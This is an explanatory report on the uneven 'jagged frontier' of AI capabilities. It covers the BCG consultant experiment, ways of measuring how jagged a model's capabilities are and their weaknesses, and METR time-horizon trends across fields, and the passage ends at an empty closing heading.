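# The jagged frontier of AI capabilities: why progress is uneven and what that means for safety and policy priorities

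## What the jagged frontier is and why the order of AI capabilities matters

In 2026 OpenAI used AI to make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer checked the result. That November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) showed leading AI models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. The right answer was four, but models from several companies got it wrong.

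Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it cannot. The boundary is jagged because it does not match what people find hard. Among tasks that a person would rate as equally difficult, some are trivial for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others are borderline or out of reach.

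Jaggedness only makes sense relative to people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares models with whole populations, because no single person is equally good at everything. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern counts as smooth, even if it is better or worse than people across the board. A mismatch with that pattern is a practical problem because people infer one ability from another. Someone who can do graduate physics can almost certainly count mugs, and employers and examiners routinely rely on such links. In *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) notes that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but she finds no such regularity in current AI.

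### Where the idea came from

An early version of this idea is Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988 and is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, machines can be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that look basic, because high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal. As a rule of thumb, then, machines should reason well and see badly. Part of this rule still holds, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. But it fits language models poorly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, a weakness few people would have expected in a computer.

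The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). There it describes how AI can easily do some tasks but not others that seem just as difficult. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term "jagged intelligence" to a message of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy's example was a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the BCG study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before.

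By February 2026, the word "jagged" was appearing in official documents. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe AI capabilities and lists counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks among the weak spots.

### The experiment with consultants

The BCG study involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers split them into two arms, each with different work. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide an individual baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. They balanced the groups by gender, location, time at the firm, openness to innovation and native language. Good performance counted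 towards participants' bonuses.

In one arm, 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks about inventing a shoe for a neglected market, including proposing ideas, dividing customers into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire the staff. These tasks were inside the frontier; the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from straightforward prompts. The other 373 consultants had a task outside the frontier. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

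The figures below come from the journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which *Organization Science* published in 2026.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Inside: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
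| Outside: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Outside: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Outside: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% better. The 2023 working paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%, and that figure still circulates. Outside the frontier, access to AI cut the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points. The consultants with the prompting guide did worst, although the gap between the two AI groups is only marginally significant.

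The coherence scores are arguably the most worrying result. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had less warning of an error.

The study supports only limited conclusions. The researchers tested a single task outside the frontier and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how hard it was to find a task that consultants would reliably do better than the AI. The 19 points therefore show how far skilled people can go wrong on a task of this kind, but not how common such tasks are. The study also measured people working with AI, not AI alone, and the frontier may differ between the two because a model's draft can be wrong and still help a user who checks it.

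The most important caveat is that the experiment used GPT-4, the strongest model available in spring 2023, and far more capable systems have since replaced it. The numbers therefore don't measure what a consultant gains or loses from AI today. The finding more likely to last is that professionals doing familiar work, with their bonuses at stake, could not tell which side of the frontier they were on.

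### Terms the subject depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Humanity's First Exam, for example, has 544 elementary prompts, some in text and some with images. A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best models of 2025 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where human experts scored 81.2%. On reading analog clocks, the top model scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. If the science baseline had been average adults, the models' lead there would have looked much larger, and the whole profile more jagged, without any change in the models.

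An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once had Claude run a small shop for its staff, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner recounts that the shop worked to some extent, but Claude passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss. Agents tend to reveal uneven capabilities because one job involves many different kinds of steps.

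A verifiable task is one whose result a person or program can check easily and reliably. Running a test suite shows whether code works, and a proof checker shows whether each line of a formal proof follows from the last. Toner's counterexample is arranging a child's summer across several camps, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious automatic check. The distinction matters because a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on such checks. The model tries a task many times, and whenever an automatic check passes, the training process strengthens whatever produced that attempt. Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, described this as the major new stage of training in 2025 and said that models picked up problem-solving strategies from it that look to people like reasoning. It is also a leading candidate, though not the only one, for why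 AI has improved so much faster in some fields than in others.

### Three things people mean by "jagged"

Much confusion comes from using one word for three patterns that have different consequences. A system can improve on one without improving on the others.

*Unevenness between fields* is the most familiar kind, as when a model is strong in mathematics and programming but weak at interpreting pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so extra reasoning does not simply close the gap. This kind of unevenness matters most to people deciding what to fund or regulate.

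*Unevenness between similar tasks* appears within a single field. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes how software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking. R&D World reports that when a version about a car wash spread online in February 2026, the company Opper tested 53 models and 42 gave the same advice. A later study of six open-source models by Yubo Li and colleagues suggests that this happens because the short distance influenced the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the purpose of the trip. Those models would presumably do fine on most questions about short journeys, where distance and purpose favor the same choice, so an average score for everyday reasoning would hide the problem.

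*Unevenness between repeated attempts* is a matter of reliability. A model can answer a question correctly one day and get it wrong the next. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they got at least one of the four right in every family. When all four had to be right, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent attempts at 97% each would all succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Because the families contain variants, the score also reflects some unevenness between similar tasks. Minimum reliability is rising. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months.

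Whether a model's unreliability matters depends on who is harmed when it fails. The same success rate can be high enough for an attack but too low for a defence. An attacker who needs only one way into a computer network can run a model a hundred times and use the attempt that worked, but a defender needs the model to block every intrusion.

### Why the order matters

Suppose only two AI abilities mattered, finding security holes in software and repairing them, and they arrived twelve months apart. The average level of AI on any given day would be the same whichever came first. But if the ability to find holes came first, attackers would spend a year able to find them faster than anyone could close them, whereas if the ability to repair them came first, that year would be spent fixing software. Morris and colleagues worry about the first case, in which an unforeseen jump in automated vulnerability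 detection could endanger power grids or banks before defences mature.

If AI takes over much of the work of developing further AI, progress could speed up in every field at once. A gap between the arrival of two abilities that would have lasted a year might then last a month, or open up before anyone has prepared. AI that speeds up general AI development but contributes little to alignment research (the work of making AI systems act as intended) would also seem to leave the world more exposed than AI that does the opposite. Strategy therefore depends largely on the order in which harmful, protective and research abilities arrive, how long the gaps between them last, and whether anyone can change the order.

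Toner thinks the answer to the last part may be yes. If all abilities rose together, it might make sense to wait for better AI before trying hard to use it for safety research, biodefence or cyberdefence. If they rise unevenly, AI could still be weak at these uses after the wait, so the case for pushing them now is stronger. Deliberately speeding up the abilities that reduce risk, relative to those that create it, is called differential AI development.

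The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that harmful and protective abilities are separable, and often they are not. A model that finds a security hole can help both an attacker and the software's owner, so much depends on who has access first and how quickly the owner can act. The argument also assumes that unevenness will last long enough to plan around, which is doubted by people who expect automated AI research to fill in the weak spots. Unevenness may also have safety benefits. A very jagged system may be less able to carry out a long, complex plan without human help, and Morris and colleagues suggest that this arguably lowers the risk of losing control of it. A smoother frontier is therefore not a goal in itself, since a model might become more dangerous when it loses its last weak spot.

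A planner who wants to act on all this first measures a system's capability profile, meaning its performance in each field instead of one overall score, against a suitable human baseline, and compares how fast the fields are changing. Test scores can mislead, so the planner checks them against real work, then looks for the causes of the differences between fields, since a trend is only worth extending if whatever drives it will continue. The planner can then forecast which abilities will come next and roughly when. To predict their effects, the planner traces each ability through a whole process, such as developing a vaccine or securing a network, and finds the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. Sensible choices about which safety research to automate first, which defensive tools to build early and which policies to prepare depend on all these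 steps. Any major model release can move tasks across the frontier, and the planner then has to start again from the measurements.

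## Measuring how uneven an AI system is

A capability profile is usually a bar chart, with one bar for each kind of task and a line showing how well people do. The analyst has to choose the tasks, the people to compare against and the unit of measurement. All three choices affect how jagged a system looks, so two honest analysts can draw very different profiles of the same model.

### Choosing the tasks and the people

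One option is to score a system on a list of cognitive abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception. Psychologists have refined these lists for over a century, and most have only ten to twenty entries. But as Morris and colleagues point out, a model's score for memory or reasoning may be a poor guide to how it does real work until someone checks how the two are related. A list modelled on human minds may also leave out abilities that people don't have.

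Practical skills, such as coding or persuasion, mean more to someone deciding whether to use or restrict a model. But the US government's O\*NET database has 232 work activities and the European Commission's ESCO has about 14,000 skills, so any shorter list is somewhat arbitrary. An analyst can also start from what people use AI for. This suits economic policy, but it lags because an ability only shows up once people are using it. Practical skills seem the best choice for judging whether harmful or protective abilities will arrive first, because "finding security holes" can have its own bar on a skills chart, whereas a cognitive chart would spread it across reasoning and several other bars.

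Any list also hides variation within its entries. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) put 155 open-ended scientific questions to 30 model variants and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each produced. The stronger models had higher averages largely because they produced many ideas on some questions, and they still ran out of ideas quickly on others. Some of that spread is to be expected because the count has no upper limit, but a single score for "scientific creativity" would be a poor guide to performance on any particular question.

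Morris and colleagues consider two main groups of people to compare AI systems with, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Average adults suit everyday use, but experts make more sense for areas like cybersecurity, where it matters whether a model can match a skilled attacker.

### The jaggedness index

Raw scores from different tests are not comparable, since 41% on one may be a better result than 80% on another. Morris and colleagues therefore measure each score by its distance from the human average, in human standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread). For each task,

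z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They then clip z at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one task at which a model is wildly superhuman would swamp the rest. The clipped scores form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation across the N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − average z)² ]

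A perfectly smooth model has an index of 0. The change between two generations, ΔJ, is the new index minus the old one, so a negative ΔJ means the profile has become smoother.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

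| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 14.25 (z = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = +0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z is 0.49, and each of its two scores is 1.50 away from that average, so J = 1.50. With only two tasks, the index is always half the gap between the two scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and J = 0.91. ΔJ is about −0.60, mostly because the visual reasoning score, the lower of the two, rose closer to the other.

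### How easily the index moves

Morris and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method. Changing one choice at a time shows how far such figures could be relied on. In the table below, the added tasks and alternative groups of people are invented, but the calculations follow the formula.

| Change | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | ΔJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
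| Add a task where both models have z = +0.5 | 1.23 | 0.85 | −0.38 |
| Add a task where both models have z = −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 | +0.06 |
| Clip at 2 instead of 3 | 1.50 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Compare mathematics with ordinary adults (average 1, standard deviation 1.5) | 2.01 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Compare visual reasoning with skilled puzzle solvers (average 85%, standard deviation 10 points) | 2.49 | 1.64 | −0.85 |

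The third row is the most troubling. Suppose the added task is reading analog clocks and neither model improves at it. The trend then flips from "smoother" to very slightly "more jagged", because the newer model's gains on other tasks widen the gap between those tasks and clock reading. Whether AI seems to be getting smoother can therefore depend on whether the measurement includes tasks it isn't getting better at.

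The limit of 3 has no effect in this example, because full marks would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47. A limit of 2 would erase most of the newer model's progress in mathematics and make the model look smoother than before.

The two groups of people are not comparable either. AIME entrants have to qualify through an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues describe their average as an expert one, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from people in general. Gemini was therefore compared with more skilled people in its strong subject than in its weak one. This narrows the gap between its scores relative to people, so the published index probably understates how jagged the models were. The last two rows each use more closely matched groups, ordinary people in one row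 and skilled people in the other, and both models look more jagged.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), by several of the same researchers, proposes a cleaner design. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with the breadth of human ability.) One large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a high school education would take the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten cognitive faculties, the AI's score would be the percentage of the sample it beats. The tasks would stay private so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

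This solves the mismatch, and a percentile is easier to understand than a z-score. But percentiles stop at the best person in the sample, so they can't show superhuman abilities. High school graduates are also the wrong comparison for dangerous expertise, since a model that scores higher on virology than 99% of adults may be no use to a virologist. The design is still mostly a plan, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems.

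### Profiles without an index

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, measures AI capabilities almost entirely by expert judgement rather than calculation. Its AI Capability Indicators, published as a beta version, cover nine domains, including language, social interaction, vision and robotic intelligence. For each domain, experts described five levels, from simple systems up to the full range of human ability, and judged which level current AI fits.

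The OECD's experts place leading language models at about level 3 for language, which means the models reliably interpret and produce correct meanings. The experts rate GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction, partly because it has no body or sense of identity. In problem solving, language models can work on problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but they are brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they can handle.

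A policymaker can read these descriptions without knowing statistics, and the split rating is more informative than an average would be. But the levels are too coarse to show much change from one year to the next, and a step from 2 to 3 in language may not be as large as the same step in creativity. The ratings are also well out of date, since they refer to models like GPT-4o.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a numerical score. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests.

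| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation across the ten abilities rising from 2.7 to 3.1 points. This is the opposite of the Gemini result, though part of the rise is an artefact, because GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and could not score any lower.

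GPT-5's zero for storing memories matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers compensate for it by letting models read very large amounts of text at once, which works for a while but fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. A system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store memories, so they recommend reporting the profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and replaces the simple average with a range of averages, some of which give much more weight to weak abilities. Under a strict geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, the single zero would turn GPT-5's 57% into 0%.

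### One general ability?

A serious objection to drawing profiles is that a single number might be enough if models that do well on one test do well on nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between those from the same category (0.79).

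This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D on the same scale and a slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the whole table of results, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude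 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in scores one general factor explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% and finds up to two further factors, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. For comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40% to 60%. An older analysis of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variation that the tests shared.

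Progress over time explains some of this. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, so any sample that mixes them will show strong correlations. When Krakauer looked within shorter periods, the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That could indicate growing specialisation, but the evidence is weak because the two periods contained only eight and four models.

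AI models can be jagged even if they share a very strong general factor. Suppose one model scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in vision, and a better one scores 90% and 50%. A single factor fully explains the difference between them, but both score 40 points lower in vision than in mathematics. The factor misses this gap because factor analysis compares models with each other, whereas jaggedness is measured against people. Real models may well follow this pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds that several AI systems have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. In the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis suggests that one axis can summarise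 people and another can summarise language models because the members of each group are fairly alike, but that the two axes correspond poorly.

The ECI therefore does not show the weaknesses that models share. A single number cannot show that the best models of 2025 are better than people at graduate science but worse at reading clocks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a narrow but dangerous system. Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity help show where a model is unusually strong. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that their scaling makes them all rise at the pace of the general index, so they cannot show which field is improving faster over the long run.

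Why the general factor exists also matters. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, and each gain costs money. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch's analysis gives a slight hint of a contingent world. After removing the general factor, it found a small, borderline pattern typical of Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, in line with Anthropic's apparent priorities. In a contingent world, deliberately speeding up protective abilities should be more feasible, since developers would already be choosing which abilities to pay for.

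### The problem of units

Averaging capability scores, or subtracting one from another, only makes sense if the units are equal, and Lewis argues that for AI capability they never are. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a student who gets six out of ten in mathematics is not 50% better at it than one who gets four. A test score is an imperfect measure of a trait, which is itself an imperfect proxy for what people care about. Scores therefore usually put two models in the right order, but they can distort the gap between them in almost any way.

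The ECI has the same problem. Epoch says a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that this is an assumption built into the formula, whose curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. He accepts that the choice of curve changes the broad picture little, and worries more about the benchmarks, because their makers design new ones to separate the latest models. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, or favour skills that the latest models happen to have, steady progress can look like acceleration.

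In the Gemini example, how uneven the progress looks depends on the unit. In human standard deviations, visual reasoning improved by 1.49 and mathematics by 0.30, so vision seems to have advanced five times as far. But the two fields improved equally if we count mistakes. The points lost in mathematics fell from 1.80 to 0.75 and the share of visual reasoning puzzles failed fell from 59% to 25%, both reductions of about 58%. Neither calculation is wrong, and there is no neutral unit for choosing between them. Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people, have more natural units, but Lewis doubts that doubling the length of a task means doubling a model's ability.

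This rules out saying that Gemini became 40% smoother, even though the index fell by 40%. It is still valid to say that Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor on both tests, or that it moved from below the human average to above it in visual reasoning, because those claims depend only on order. It is probably also valid to say that one gap is larger than another when the difference is very large. Lewis gives the example of democracy, which has no proper unit, although the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States.

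A profile is therefore most useful when read bar by bar, to see which abilities have passed a stated group of people and which remain far behind. The index is better used as a signal to recheck the bars, and only when the tasks, people and clipping limit have stayed the same. For a decision about a particular risk, Lewis would move to concrete indicators as soon as possible. In cybersecurity, these include recorded attacks, insurance premiums and newly catalogued software flaws. Each is an imperfect measure, but people already understand its units.

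## Comparing the pace of progress in different fields

Percentage scores on different tests can't show whether AI is improving faster at programming or at driving, because they don't share a unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lewis's doubt about this unit still applies, but working time at least puts a coding test and a mathematics contest on the same scale, and it allows an estimate of the horizon's doubling time.

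### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks it gives to AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

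METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%. On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the curve predicts the following.

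| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Extending the formula to 99% gives 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. METR's original suite had about 170 tasks in total.

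A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the frontier can be jagged even among tasks of similar length in one field. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

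### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's original tasks were nearly all software and research work. Time horizons on them had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* provided METR's first comparison across fields by applying a similar method to public scores on nine existing benchmarks.

| Field | 50% horizon | Pace |
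|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla's FSD system) | Measured differently, by time between failures | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

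The software results were therefore not peculiar to METR's own tests. Models were nearly as capable in contest mathematics and written science questions, and were improving about as fast. Their performance on computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate. METR suggests that inaccurate mouse clicks may help explain the gap, since they caused 75% of the failures examined for one benchmark. But models also did badly on a benchmark that let them read the page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks can't fully explain it.

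Self-driving was the outlier, with 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. That is still exponential growth, and METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it amounts to an increase of about 1.5 times a year, compared with eight times for a field that doubles every four months.

These numbers are less precise than they look in the table. For one mathematics contest, METR estimated how test-takers should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. Kwa timed himself on another set of problems. For several benchmarks, the only published result was an overall score, which isn't enough to calculate both the horizon and the slope of the curve (β), so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon.

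That assumption can change the estimate a lot. If every task in a benchmark takes half an hour and a model scores 80%, assuming a β of 0.6 gives a horizon of 149 minutes. If β is actually 1.2, the horizon is 67 minutes. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test with a steep slope, METR found that the shortcut gave a strong model a much longer horizon than the detailed data did. Errors of this size probably don't change the broad groupings, because the gap between them is 40 to 100 times, but they may erase smaller differences, such as those between mathematics and science questions.

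### Turning a gap into months

A 50-fold gap sounds enormous, but when a field grows exponentially the more useful number is how long it takes to cover that distance:

lag = log₂(size of the gap) × doubling time

A field 50 times behind the leader needs about 5.6 doublings to reach the leader's present position, which takes about 23 months at four months per doubling. A 40-fold gap would take 21 months and a 100-fold gap 27, so the estimate depends only weakly on the exact size of the gap. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. Counting from METR's March 2025 comparison, computer use would reach the level software had then in about February 2027, a prediction that later scores can test.

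The doubling time matters much more. In the table below, which uses illustrative figures, the leading field starts with a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months, while the lagging field starts at 2 minutes.

| Lagging field's doubling time | Time until it reaches 100 minutes | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 12.5-fold |
| 4 months | 23 months | 50-fold |
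| 6 months | 34 months | 200-fold |
| 20 months | 9 years 5 months | About 1,400-fold |

If both fields double every four months, the ratio stays at 50 and the lagging field stays 23 months behind. If the lagging field is even slightly slower, the ratio grows without limit. With doubling times of 4 and 20 months, for example, the ratio doubles every five months. Even if the lagging field doubled every three months, it would need about five and a half years to catch up, because the leader would still be doubling every four.

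The 2025 estimates were too imprecise to determine which row of this table applied to computer use. Doubling times ranged from two to six months within the leading group alone, and the computer-use figures were among the least certain in the study. "Growing at a similar rate" could therefore mean that the gap was closing, holding steady or widening.

If the lag is steady, people planning defences can expect whatever happens in the leading field to happen in the other about two years later. They can't predict the timing this way if the gap is widening, and the slower field could then delay any project that depends on it by a decade.

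### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tests could barely measure the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. By May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

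A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten each year, whereas the old seven-month trend multiplied it by a little over three. The 3.6-month figure doesn't quite match the growth in the best horizon, which rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The mismatch is unsurprising, since the tasks have changed and a fitted trend does not have to pass through its endpoints. It does suggest treating the doubling time as somewhere between 3.5 and a little over 4 months, which is still much shorter than seven.

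The update also covered work that is hard to score, where progress is real but harder to quantify. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though the bar may have been lower than usefulness. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

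Moving from clearly below a bar to just above it in a year is an improvement, but it has no doubling time, so nobody can calculate whether judgement is falling further behind coding or improving at the same pace. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Real research seems to fall between the two kinds of task. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, far fewer than a 27-hour horizon would suggest.

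### Where the fields stood at the end of 2026

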